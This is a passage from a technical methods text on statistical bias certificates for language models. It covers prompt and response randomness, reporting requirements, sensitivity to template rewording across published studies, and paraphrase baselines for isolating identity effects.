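Very different models can have the same average. Suppose one model has c(x) = 0.9 for every prefix, and another always passes with 90% of prefixes and always fails with the rest. Both have C = 0.9, and no certificate with one response per prompt can tell them apart. The difference matters to users because someone who gets a biased answer from the first model will probably get a better one by repeating the prompt, while the second model will fail again.

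Taking several responses to each prompt would separate the two, but the tester can't count the repeats as extra draws. Suppose they test the second model with only 5 prefixes and take 10 pairs of responses for each. There is a 59% chance that none of the 5 prefixes is a bad one, in which case all 50 pairs will pass. The usual formula would then give a lower bound of 0.929, which is above the true value.

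Repeated runs can also change a headline figure. Without any prefix, the first version of the paper reported that 45.8% of the DecodingTrust pairs were biased for Vicuna 13B. The final version, which ran each pair five times and averaged the verdicts, implies 11.3%. The two figures fit the same data if the first version counted a pair as biased whenever any of its five runs was. On that reading, 27 of the 240 runs were biased, spread over 22 of the 48 pairs. If every pair had the same 11.3% chance of a biased verdict on each run, about 22 pairs would have at least one. Most of the apparent bias could therefore come from randomness in the answers rather than from particular stereotypes.

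*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* isolates the second random process by fixing one prompt and bounding the probability of a harmful answer to it. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to rob a bank, and each method could generate only 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which gave 95% intervals from 0 to about 0.1. The paper's method searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. This gave a lower bound of about one in a million at one temperature setting, which rules out a perfectly safe model but is still far below the upper bound of 0.1. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and extending it to a distribution of prompts remains future work.

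In the privacy tests in *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two levels. They drew 50 prompts and, for each one, used BEAVER to bound the probability that the model would not reveal a private email address. They then computed bounds on the average of this probability over all prompts. For Qwen-3 4B, these bounds were 0.52 to 0.76, averaged over ten specifications. With one ordinary response per prompt, the Clopper-Pearson bounds were 0.94 to 0.99.

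These intervals don't overlap because the first covers every response the model could generate, while the second reflects only the model's default way of choosing words, as Chaudhary and colleagues explain. Bias certificates also depend on how the model chooses words. In LLMCert-B, the models picked each token from only the ten most probable candidates, so their certificates don't cover a product that allows less probable ones.

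### What a published certificate must state

Readers can't interpret the two bounds without knowing how the tester produced them. At a minimum, a certificate should include:

- **The system under test.** This means the exact model version, the test dates, the system prompt, the temperature and any limit on which tokens the model may choose. It should also mention safety filters. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemini with its filters off, so their bounds don't describe what a user of the filtered product would see.
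- **The prompt distribution.** Readers need the templates, the identity terms and the probability of each random choice, preferably as code that they can run.
- **The counts n and k, as well as the bounds.** Anyone can then recompute the interval and notice inconsistencies. For example, 50 draws can't give a 95% interval of 0.94 to 0.99, because even a flawless run has a lower bound of 0.929. The privacy figures in *Lumos* presumably pool several sets of 50.
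- **The confidence level and the stopping rule.** The tester should state whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided and whether they fixed n in advance. If they looked at the results along the way, they should give the number of looks and the correction.
- **The number of responses per prompt,** and how the tester combined them into one verdict.
- **The number of certificates in the whole exercise.** This includes any that the tester decided not to publish. A vendor who runs 20 certificates and publishes the best one has not earned 95% confidence in it.
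- **The detector.** Its error rates on similar responses belong here, along with its treatment of refusals.
- **A sample of the responses.** It should include every flagged set if there are only a few, so that readers can judge for themselves whether the detector was right.

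## Testing whether rewording a template changes the verdict

Each LLMCert-B certificate covers only one wording, so it can't show whether the model would still pass if users phrased the request differently. To find out, a tester has to try rewordings of the template that keep its meaning and identity slot.

### The 2022 experiments

The best-known test of this kind is *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022). It is now mostly of historical interest because it tested only RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that fills in blanks or, after extra training, classifies text. The researchers took 14 templates from earlier bias tests and wrote 90 variants by hand. Some variants changed the tense or punctuation, swapped active for passive voice, or used a synonym. Others added a few words without changing the main content. A small group of language-processing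 experts reviewed the variants and decided by majority vote which to keep. Nobody chose variants for their effect on RoBERTa, so the results don't come from a search for wordings that make it fail.

Seven of the templates came from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentiment test. For each one, Seshadri and colleagues compared the scores of the male and female versions with a paired t-test. They then classified the template as having higher scores for men, higher scores for women, or no significant difference. Six of the seven originals had higher scores for men. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 fell into a different category from their original. Nine lost a significant difference, three gained one, and one switched from favouring men to favouring women.

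A third of the verdicts changed, but this is less serious than it sounds. A verdict can change when a gap moves only slightly, from just above the threshold of significance to just below it, and the t-tests don't show whether the original and the rewording differ significantly from each other. Most of the rewordings (28 of 40) still gave men higher scores, and only one gave women higher scores.

In the second task, inference, the model reads a sentence such as "An accountant ate a bagel" and decides whether "A man ate a bagel" follows from it. The right answer is always that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The share of such answers differed by −0.114 between the female and male versions. When Seshadri and colleagues put both sentences into the passive voice, the difference became 0.175, so the direction of the bias reversed.

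For toxicity detection, they added up how far each identity term's error rate was from the overall rate. Averaged over 43 rewordings, the total for harmless sentences wrongly flagged as toxic fell from 7.69 to 5.78, while the total for toxic sentences that the model missed rose from 1.22 to 2.77. The total for wrongly flagged sentences was still larger overall, but the total for missed sentences was larger for templates of the form "Being ___ is ...".

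The most striking result came from a fill-in-the-blank test, which used the template "[person] is [trait]" and measured the percentage of traits that the model associated more with male words than with female ones. For positive traits, the percentage was 21.7% with "is", 66.5% with "was" and 6.1% with "can be described as". Seshadri and colleagues conclude that a single template isn't a reliable guide to the model's associations.

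They are right about that, but the percentages for negative traits moved in the same way: 21.1%, 71.0% and 2.7%. Under each wording, the figures for good and bad traits were within five points of each other, so none of the three shows the model linking good traits to one gender and bad traits to the other. Changing the verb seems to have shifted nearly all the traits together, towards men or towards women. Because the measure only counts which side of zero each trait falls on, a modest shift could have produced a large swing in the percentages. The other two variants, "tends to be" and "is prone to being", are also doubtful as rewordings, since people don't normally say that someone is prone to being honest. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their variants need not be exact paraphrases.

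### Masked models, reward models and ratings of places

Later work found large effects too, though some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. Shrestha and colleagues tested BERT-large, another model that fills in blanks, on templates with the word "personality" ("My mother possesses a cautious personality") and without it ("My mother is cautious"). The model showed a bias towards men on the templates without the word and no bias on the others. On traits related to empathy, the bias score was 2.49 without the word and 0.07 with it. However, one of the templates with the word was "People admire her because of her cautious personality", which makes a different claim, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word.

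In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five reward models, which score responses during the training of chat models. Each model scored pairs of sentences that continued a short text, one matching a stereotype and one contradicting it, and the higher-scoring sentence counted as the model's choice. A second template added the instruction "Continue the following text with one more sentence." This changed 13% to 23% of the choices, depending on the model. InternLM2-7B scored the sentence contradicting the stereotype higher in 59% of pairs without the instruction and 45% with it. For ArmoRM-8B, the share rose from 46% to 51%, and for the other three models it barely changed.

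These totals combine several kinds of bias. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez looked at gender, profession and race separately, every score that clearly differed from zero kept its sign. InternLM2-7B's reversal must therefore have come mainly from categories in which it had shown no clear preference before. In a separate test with sentences that differed only in a pronoun, Skywork-8B preferred the male version under both templates, in 73% of pairs under the first and 61% under the second.

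As a control, they also scored identical inputs again with a different batch size (the number of inputs the hardware processes at once), which should make no difference. The different batch size changed up to 4.3% of the choices about stereotypes and between 2% and 20% of the choices about pronouns. Adding an instruction changed 9% to 32% of the pronoun choices, so numerical noise may explain a good part of those changes.

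When two templates disagree, one of them may be a bad test, in which case averaging their results makes little sense. The first template in this study gave the reward models no instruction, although they were trained on conversations. On an ethics test from the same paper, replacing an ill-fitting question with a suitable instruction raised one model's accuracy from 39% to 99.6%.

The November 2026 study *Seeing Is Locating* has a similar complication. In it, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of possible answers instead of writing text. Two of these, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, rated the residents of 500 places for intelligence and other qualities, given only the coordinates or the name of each place. An unbiased model should give ratings that have nothing to do with local living conditions. Wongso and colleagues therefore calculated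 the correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, where a negative figure means lower ratings for poorer places. They wanted to know whether the models had learned to look fair on the published prompt alone, so they repeated the test with four variants. These are GPT-6 Luna's results for intelligence:

| Version of the prompt | Correlation (coordinates) | Correlation (place name) | Refusals (coordinates) | Refusals (place name) |
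|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | −0.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | −0.42 | 4% | 21% |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | −0.60 | 0% | 8% |
| Scale of 1 to 5 | −0.21 | −0.31 | 17% | 17% |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | −0.01 | 61% | 36% |

Neither model looked less biased under the original wording alone. Jev-1.14 was steadier, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.90 throughout and no refusals.

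Reversing the scale, so that 0.0 meant the highest intelligence, raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate from 10% to 61%. Wongso and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning, but it changes the task and can lead models to make mistakes. When Jev-1.14 had to rate infant mortality itself on a reversed scale, its ratings lost nearly all their relation to the true figures. The two ordinary rewordings changed GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points, which is still enough to affect a certificate if its detector counts refusals as passing.

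### Chat models

Gan, Dong and Li (2026) ran the test most relevant to current certificates in *BiAxisBias*. They showed 200 stereotyped statements to eight chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked whether the model agreed with each one, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once across the five wordings in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

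Some of those answers would have changed even without rewording. On a subset of 320 combinations, asking the same question three times changed 6.3% of the answers, even at a temperature of zero, while using three different wordings changed 10.5% on average. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7.5 percentage points. When Gan and colleagues treated both the models and the statements as samples from larger groups, the interval widened to between −2.4 and 11.1 points, so other models might not show the same effect.

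The overall scores are stronger evidence that wording matters. Across the five wordings, the share of statements that a model agreed with varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, 10 for GPT-5.4, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Llama-3 70B. Random changes would mostly cancel out in these scores. Two identical calls disagreed on about 4% of statements, and if those changes went in random directions, a model's score would typically vary by only 2 or 3 points across five repeats of one question. The wording therefore seems to shift many answers in the same direction.

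Rewording the question affected the models' rankings less. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes under every wording, and the rankings were almost identical for four of the five questions. With the fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", 14% of the pairs of models switched order, mostly in the middle of the table. Changing the type of task had a bigger effect. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into other formats, such as a choice between two sentences, 9 of the 28 pairs of models switched order at least once.

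Their test measures agreement with stereotypes, while a certificate compares groups, but a change in agreement can still affect the certificate under LLMCert-B's agreement rule. Suppose a model agrees with stereotypes about each group 5% of the time under one wording and 15% under another. By the formula for chance mismatches, the rule would flag 9.5% of pairs under the first wording and 25.5% under the second. The certified rate would drop by 16 points, even though the model treats the groups alike under both wordings.

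The detector can also cause part of an apparent wording effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring rules that misread correct answers, and that scores and rankings are much more stable when a language model is the judge. That research concerns accuracy, but a rule that searches for "I agree" and "I disagree" can also misread answers. For example, it would miss the reply "No, it isn't" to the question "Is this a statement you agree with?" Gan and colleagues required a YES or NO in a fixed place, so misread answers probably explain little of their result.

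A model that gives consistent answers across rewordings can still be biased. Marcuzzi and colleagues built 54 variants of each prompt by combining three versions each of the header, instructions and footer with two orderings. Results varied less across these variants when the models reasoned step by step before answering, but this reasoning also strengthened the models' preferences when they had to choose between two groups.

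These studies suggest that rewording seldom reverses a strong bias. It more often changes individual verdicts, the size of the measured rate, and the order of models with similar scores. This is a problem for certificates, which report a rate. With 1,000 draws, the bounds stay within about 3 points of the observed rate, but the choice among five near-identical questions moved scores by 5 to 14 points.

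### Drawing the wording at random

The remedy, as in the reference-writing example, is to vary the wording between draws too. The certificate then covers the average pass rate over all the wordings, weighted by the probability of each.

Suppose there are ten wordings, all equally likely. For seven of them the detector passes 99% of sets, and for the other three it passes 60%. Then

C = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.873.

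A tester who uses only one wording will get one of two very different certificates, neither close to this figure. The table shows typical results at 95% confidence.

| Wording | Passes in 50 draws | Bounds | Passes in 1,000 draws | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good wording throughout | 50 | 0.93–1 | 990 | 0.98–0.995 |
| One bad wording throughout | 30 | 0.45–0.74 | 600 | 0.57–0.63 |
| A fresh wording for each draw | 44 | 0.76–0.95 | 873 | 0.85–0.89 |

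Each certificate is valid for its own prompt distribution, but the first two provide little information about the question in general. If the tester picks a single wording at random and makes 50 draws, the bounds exclude 0.873 about 94% of the time. Extra draws make this worse because they narrow the interval around that wording's rate.

Gan and colleagues measured how much it helps to spread a sample over many templates. They simulated tests by resampling 200 answers per model from those they had already collected, then compared each result with the average over all 360 templates that gave a clear yes-or-no reading. A test that put all 200 statements into one template missed this average by 10.6 percentage points, while one that drew 200 random combinations of template and statement missed it by 1.9. The single-template test also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with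 4.8% for the random combinations. Balancing the sample across types of template made little further difference.

These figures overstate what a tester would gain from varying the wording alone, since the 360 templates also differed in task, tone and the role assigned to the model. A random sample from a list is also expected to come close to that list's average. The result illustrates well how much a single template can mislead, but it can't show how well the average predicts answers to templates outside the list.

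### Many trials on a few wordings

A tester might write five wordings, run 200 trials on each, and report a certificate based on 1,000 draws. This is fine for those five wordings, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model responds to other wordings than 1,000 independent draws would be, because trials that share a wording tend to pass or fail together.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem, which also arises when interviewers question many people in a few villages. With w wordings drawn at random from a large pool and m trials on each, the effective number of independent draws is

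n_eff = wm / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the share of the variance in the verdicts that comes from differences between wordings. Suppose that 30% of the wordings in the pool are bad, with the same pass rates as before. The steps are:

1. The variance between wordings is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.99 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.032.
2. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.873 × 0.127 ≈ 0.111.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives r ≈ 0.29.
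4. With w = 5 and m = 200, the effective number of draws is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.29) ≈ 17.

A million trials on the same five wordings would give only as much information as about 17 independent draws, because the effective number of draws can't exceed w/r. There is also a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five wordings are good, in which case the tester would probably publish bounds of about 0.98 to 0.995 for a pool whose true rate is 0.873.

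The earlier certificate for ten wordings doesn't have this problem, even though each wording comes up about 100 times in 1,000 draws, because it covers only those ten wordings and each draw from the list is independent. The problem returns if someone reads the certificate as covering every way of asking the question. The ten wordings are then a sample of ten, and the 1,000 trials give about as much information as 34 independent draws.

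The statistical model that Shrestha and colleagues used, which treats templates as a source of random variation, partly accounts for this. But in their model, a template can only raise or lower the scores for men and women together and can't change the gap between them, although their comparison of templates with and without "personality" suggests that the gap depends heavily on the template. A model that let the gap vary between templates would give wider confidence intervals, probably much wider with only six templates.

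For a certificate, avoiding the problem is simpler. If the claim is about a fixed list of wordings, the tester can draw from that list. If it is about how people ask in practice, each trial needs a newly drawn wording, for example from a large collection of users' messages.

### Finding the worst wording

The average pass rate can be high even when one wording fails often. If nine of the ten wordings have a pass rate of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.60, then C is 0.951, and 1,000 draws typically give bounds of about 0.94 to 0.96. A user who always uses the tenth wording will still get a biased pair of answers 40% of the time. If a company builds that wording into a button in its software, everyone who uses the button will face the same failure rate.

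To catch this, the tester can certify each wording separately, with 100 draws per wording so that the total is still 1,000. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the ten certificates, as before, keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%, so a reader can safely single out the lowest. The bad wording would then typically get bounds of 0.45 to 0.73, and a good one with a single failure would get 0.92 to 1. These intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so the tester can tell which wording needs attention.

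The tester can also use the same 1,000 verdicts to compute the certificate for the average. With exactly 100 draws per wording, the total number of passes varies slightly less than it would if the tester drew the wording at random each time. The usual Clopper-Pearson bounds are therefore still valid for an equally weighted average, but slightly wider than necessary.

### A procedure for testing wordings

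No published standard specifies how many rewordings are enough. The number needed depends on the smallest share of bad wordings the tester wants to detect. If 30% of acceptable wordings are bad, ten chosen at random will include at least one bad wording 97% of the time. If only 10% are bad, ten will include one 65% of the time, and it takes about 30 to raise this to 96%. The reference-writing template described earlier has six phrasings, which is probably too few.

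These percentages are valid only if the wordings are a random sample. Ten variants written by one person in an afternoon are not a random sample and tend to resemble one another, as the five questions in *BiAxisBias* do. Real users' requests are a better source. A language model can also suggest wordings, if people check them.

The hardest part is checking the rewordings. Reviewers need to decide whether a good response to the original would also be a good response to the rewording, and whether the identity term plays the same role in both. Gan and colleagues banned words such as "true" and "acceptable" from their questions, because asking whether a statement is true is different from asking whether the model agrees with it. A similar rule would exclude reversed rating scales and new instructions about the format of the answer.

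It would also exclude changes of tone. Zhou (2026), in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, tested six models with slang, emoji and sarcasm. Zhou found that the form of expression affects the results, and warns against taking a lower bias score under sarcasm as a sign of less bias. Sarcasm is worth testing because people write this way, but a sarcastic prompt means something different and should have its own certificate.

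A reasonable procedure for a bias certificate is:

1. Collect at least ten rewordings, or about 30 if a rare bad wording would be costly, before running the model on any of them.
2. Have at least three people review each one without seeing the model's responses. Seshadri and colleagues accepted a majority vote, but for a certificate it is safer to drop any wording that a reviewer thinks changes the request.
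3. Publish the final list and the probability of each wording. After this point, nobody should remove a wording because of its results.
4. Collect the responses with an equal number of draws per wording, or draw the wording afresh each time if some are more common than others. Every prompt in a set must have the same wording.
5. Rerun some of the sets without any change, to learn how often the verdict changes by chance. (Separating the effect of identity from the effect of an equally small edit needs a further control, the paraphrase baseline.)
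6. Report the bounds for the average, along with the number of draws, passes and refusals for each wording.
7. Give the text of the worst wording and its joint bounds, and include some of the responses that the detector flagged.

If the worst wording's joint bounds are well below those of the other wordings, the tester should read the responses to it before concluding that the model is biased. The wording may be ambiguous, or the detector may be misclassifying the responses. If the responses really are biased, the average is the wrong basis for a deployment decision, at least for a company that can't control how its users phrase their requests.

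## Separating the effect of identity from sensitivity to any edit

If a model's answer can change when "short" becomes "brief", some answers will also change when "man" becomes "woman", whether or not the model is sensitive to gender itself. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this effect with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing a sentence in a way that changed about as many tokens changed 14.1%.

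Yang and colleagues argue that testers need a paraphrase baseline before they conclude that the model is sensitive to gender. This baseline is the change in output caused by harmless edits of the same size as the identity swap. A tester who saw only the first figure would probably draw that conclusion without one.

### Why one changed word is several changes

The argument comes from medical statistics. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery performed by different surgeons. If a patient would survive with one surgeon and die with another, "the effect of surgery" on that patient has no single value. Researchers who speak of one effect are assuming that the version of the treatment does not change the outcome. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance.

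A prompt can also convey a patient's gender with "male", "he", "Mr" or a first name. Each choice changes the text in other ways, such as how common the phrase is and how it splits into tokens. If the model reacts to those details, part of the measured effect comes from the wording rather than the gender.

VanderWeele and Hernan point out that an average over versions of a treatment can still be useful, such as to a patient who can't choose the surgeon. Certificates that draw identity terms at random rely on the same idea. But averaging over "male", "he" and "Mr" doesn't remove the effect of editing the text, since every version involves an edit. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the identity swap with edits that don't change identity.

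Some epidemiologists think the demand for precisely defined treatments goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop researchers from counting states such as obesity or male gender as causes. The objection has less force for prompts, because a tester can always make a modest, well-defined claim about the effect of replacing one word with another, although calling that effect gender bias is harder to justify.

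### The matched-paraphrase procedure

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues compare two edits:

1. They make the identity swap and calculate the share of tokens it changed.
2. They have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt, changing a similar share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If it fails, they keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target.
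3. They run the tested model on the original, the swapped prompt and the paraphrase.
4. They measure how far each edit moved the output, and test whether the swap moved it further on average.

The matching in step 2 matters because larger edits change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, and 14% of its answers when they altered 60% of the tokens.

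The simplest measure of movement is the flip rate, the share of prompts whose answer changes. It misses any shift that leaves the preferred answer in place, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. To detect such shifts, Yang and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for each possible answer before the edit, P, with those after it, Q. One measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

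KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) ),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02 and a flip rate of zero.

Each prompt then has two divergences, one for the swap and one for the paraphrase. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the swap's divergence is larger on average. Flip rates have only one value per dataset, so Yang and colleagues resample the prompts many times to see how much the difference between the two rates varies.

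None of these measures records the direction of a shift. For that they use a regression,

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the model's score on the swapped text minus its score on the baseline text, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. If editing the text raises every score a little, the effect cancels out when there are equal numbers of swaps in each direction. What remains in β is the part that depends on gender.

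As a check, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The swap flipped 87% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 96% from the 70B version, far more than paraphrasing did. The procedure can therefore detect a very large effect, but this check gives little evidence about whether it can detect small ones.

### Medical cases

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, had reported that language models react more than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They edited medical cases in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant language, or adding colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about treatment. The measure of stability was the mutual information between the answers before and after an edit,

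MI = Σ p(a,b) log( p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ),

where p(a,b) is the share of cases with answer a before the edit and b after it. Higher values are supposed to mean steadier decisions, and the students scored higher than the models.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model part with 100 cases and two Llama 3.1 models, adding paraphrases. They used flip rate, the two divergences, mutual information and a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no answers, for 120 tests in all. After correction for multiple tests, only five showed a larger effect for an edit than for paraphrasing. All five involved colourful language, not gender, and the smaller model. Twelve of the 14 effects that exceeded the models' ordinary sampling noise did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, although the two comparisons used different statistics.

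This result undermines the claim that the models were especially sensitive to gender. It doesn't show that they were as consistent as the students, since nobody gave the students paraphrases. The original comparison is also flawed because mutual information can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same. Llama 3.1 8B recommended tests or other resources in 99% of cases, so even if it never changed an answer, its score would be only 0.06. Someone who said "yes" half the time and changed one answer in five could score 0.19. The models may have scored lower than the students partly because their answers were lopsided.

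On the same 919 MedQA questions, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, with a p-value of 0.038. This is modest evidence of a gender effect, in a model that changed fewer answers overall than the smaller one. For the smaller model, the p-value of 0.272 implies a 95% interval of very roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for how much more often answers changed after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. The data therefore don't rule out a gender effect of 3 points, which would matter in medicine.

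### The missing direction

The re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions that Tamkin and colleagues built, seems to weaken earlier claims of bias the most. Yang and colleagues compared 14 demographic profiles with a baseline of a 60-year-old white man. On Llama 3.1 70B, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, a large shift in the same direction as the published result for Claude 2.0. However, none of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from the effect of paraphrasing on either Llama model.

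These tests can miss a consistent preference for one group. Suppose the model starts undecided on every question, the swap always raises the log odds by 1, and paraphrasing raises them by 1 half the time and lowers them by 1 the other half. The divergences are then identical, so the tests would find no difference, even though only the swap favours a group. Yang and colleagues didn't use the regression because each contrast compares a group with a fixed reference and has no natural opposite. But they had already collected the log odds for all three versions of each prompt, so they could have run a paired test on the signed shifts. Until someone does, "0 of 14" is weak evidence against a consistent preference.

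Signed tests are also much more sensitive. Suppose paraphrasing changes the log odds at random, with a standard deviation of 2, and a gender swap does the same but adds a consistent shift of −0.5. The average squared change, which is roughly proportional to the divergence when the divergence is small, rises only from 4 to 4.25. The average signed change over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06, so a shift of −0.5 would be easy to detect.

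Yang and colleagues found such a shift in Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each, and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Changing a biography to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by 0.49 for the 32B model and 0.52 for the 8B model. At even odds, a shift of 0.5 would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The models' odds were almost never even, so the swap changed the answer only 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

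This is good evidence that gender itself affects the models' judgement, although some of the effect could be reasonable inference, since most nurses are women. A certificate based on the final answers would barely reflect this effect. It could matter more with vaguer biographies, where the models would be less confident.

The re-analysis of Q-Pain, 50 cases about pain treatment, is less convincing. The original work had found racial disparities in GPT-2 Large, an old and small model. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, and in four of these, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. This shows that swapping identity and paraphrasing both matter, but doesn't test whether they matter equally. Paraphrasing also shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons (before correction for multiple tests), so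 the paraphrases were not neutral. A separate regression found no significant racial effect against the paraphrase baseline in GPT-2 Large or two Qwen3 models. This is better evidence, but it comes from only 50 cases.

### Choosing a fair baseline

No paraphrase is guaranteed to preserve meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, "a somewhat intense ache" becomes "a fairly intense ache", which a doctor might reasonably read as slightly worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such paraphrases inflate the baseline and make real identity effects harder to detect. The style edits were also difficult to match in size because they often rewrote most of the text. Only 43 of the 196 paraphrases with target edit sizes above 20% came close enough to the target (22%), compared with 98% of those matched to gender edits.

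Changing how a fact is framed would make an even worse baseline, because the edit would be expected to affect the model's output even though the facts stay the same. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) treats the change from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died" as a separate source of bias to test for.

A control edit is worth matching to the identity edit in oddness as well as size. A placebo word in the same position might reproduce the oddness of "a White cartoonist", while swapping "short" for "brief" doesn't. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" before mentions of people in a multiple-choice fairness test and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy. On average over five models, "Black" raised the score by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008.

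In that test, adding an adjective doesn't by itself explain the effect of "Black". But the average came almost entirely from three of the models, and Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for it. One placebo word is also too few, for the same reason that one template is.

### What a null result can support

"Not significantly different from paraphrasing" can mean that the identity effect is tiny or that the sample was too small. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show how to tell these apart in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. In some rankings, they used names from a single demographic group, split arbitrarily, as a placebo. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple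 tests.

They then worked out which effects the data could exclude. Before running a larger hiring test, they set a limit of 0.067 ranking positions, the largest disparity in an earlier study. The new data put an upper bound of 0.052 positions on any ranking penalty, so a penalty of the published size was implausible. Their data on lending and medical triage couldn't exclude a penalty of the published size.

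They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test the analysis. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but its estimate for a planted 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against reading their null result as a certificate of fairness. Yang and colleagues' results would be more useful with similar detection limits, since a hospital needs to know how large a gender effect could still be present.

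### Adding paraphrases to a certificate

The paraphrase argument does not change a certificate's bounds, because their calculation does not depend on why the responses differed, but it does affect what the tester may call the flagged sets. Chaudhary and colleagues define bias in one place as disparate treatment or outcomes when the group varies, but elsewhere they describe unbiased responses as free of disparities "owing to" the group. A certificate supports a claim about how often disparities occur, but the tester needs a baseline to say what caused them.

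Adding a paraphrase comparison takes a third prompt per draw. In the reference-writing example, the first two prompts might begin "Write a short reference for a male nurse" and "Write a short reference for a female nurse". The tester picks one at random and replaces "short" with "brief". The detector then compares the male and female responses, and also compares the responses to the chosen prompt and its paraphrase. The *Lumos* program that Chaudhary and colleagues give for the engineer pair would need a second call to the detector and one more prompt, which means 50% more responses from the tested model.

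The tester now has two flagged rates to bound, and can split the error allowance between them so that each Clopper-Pearson interval has 97.5% confidence. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does the same to bound two kinds of wrong answer. Subtracting opposite ends of the intervals gives bounds on the excess, the flagged rate for swaps minus the flagged rate for paraphrases. Here are two imaginary models with 1,000 draws each:

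| | Swaps flagged | Paraphrases flagged | Bounds on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 (12.6%–17.7%) | 140 (11.6%–16.6%) | −4 to +6 points |
| Model B | 150 (12.6%–17.7%) | 60 (4.4%–7.9%) | +5 to +13 points |

Both models would get the same ordinary certificate, with C between about 0.83 and 0.87. Only Model B has been shown to be more sensitive to the identity term than to rewording. Model A might be too, since its excess could be as high as 6 points. This comparison needs a large sample, because with 50 draws and rates similar to Model B's (8 swaps and 3 paraphrases flagged), the bounds on the excess would be −12 and +30 points.

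It is important to choose at random which prompt to paraphrase, because the excess of flagged swaps over flagged paraphrases can otherwise depend on the group chosen. The model in the earlier example agrees with stereotypes 10% of the time for one group and 30% for the other, so LLMCert-B's agreement rule flags 34% of swaps. If paraphrasing has no effect on how often the model agrees, the rule flags 18% of paraphrases for the first group and 42% for the second. The excess would then be +16 points if only the first group's prompts were paraphrased and −8 points if only the second's were. With a random choice, the paraphrase rate averages 30% and the excess is 4 points.

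In general, for agreement rates p and q, the excess is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The baseline removes the chance mismatches that dominate this rule, so a model that treats both groups alike gets an excess of zero. But a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups gives an excess of only 4 points, so the counts of mismatches in each direction are still useful.

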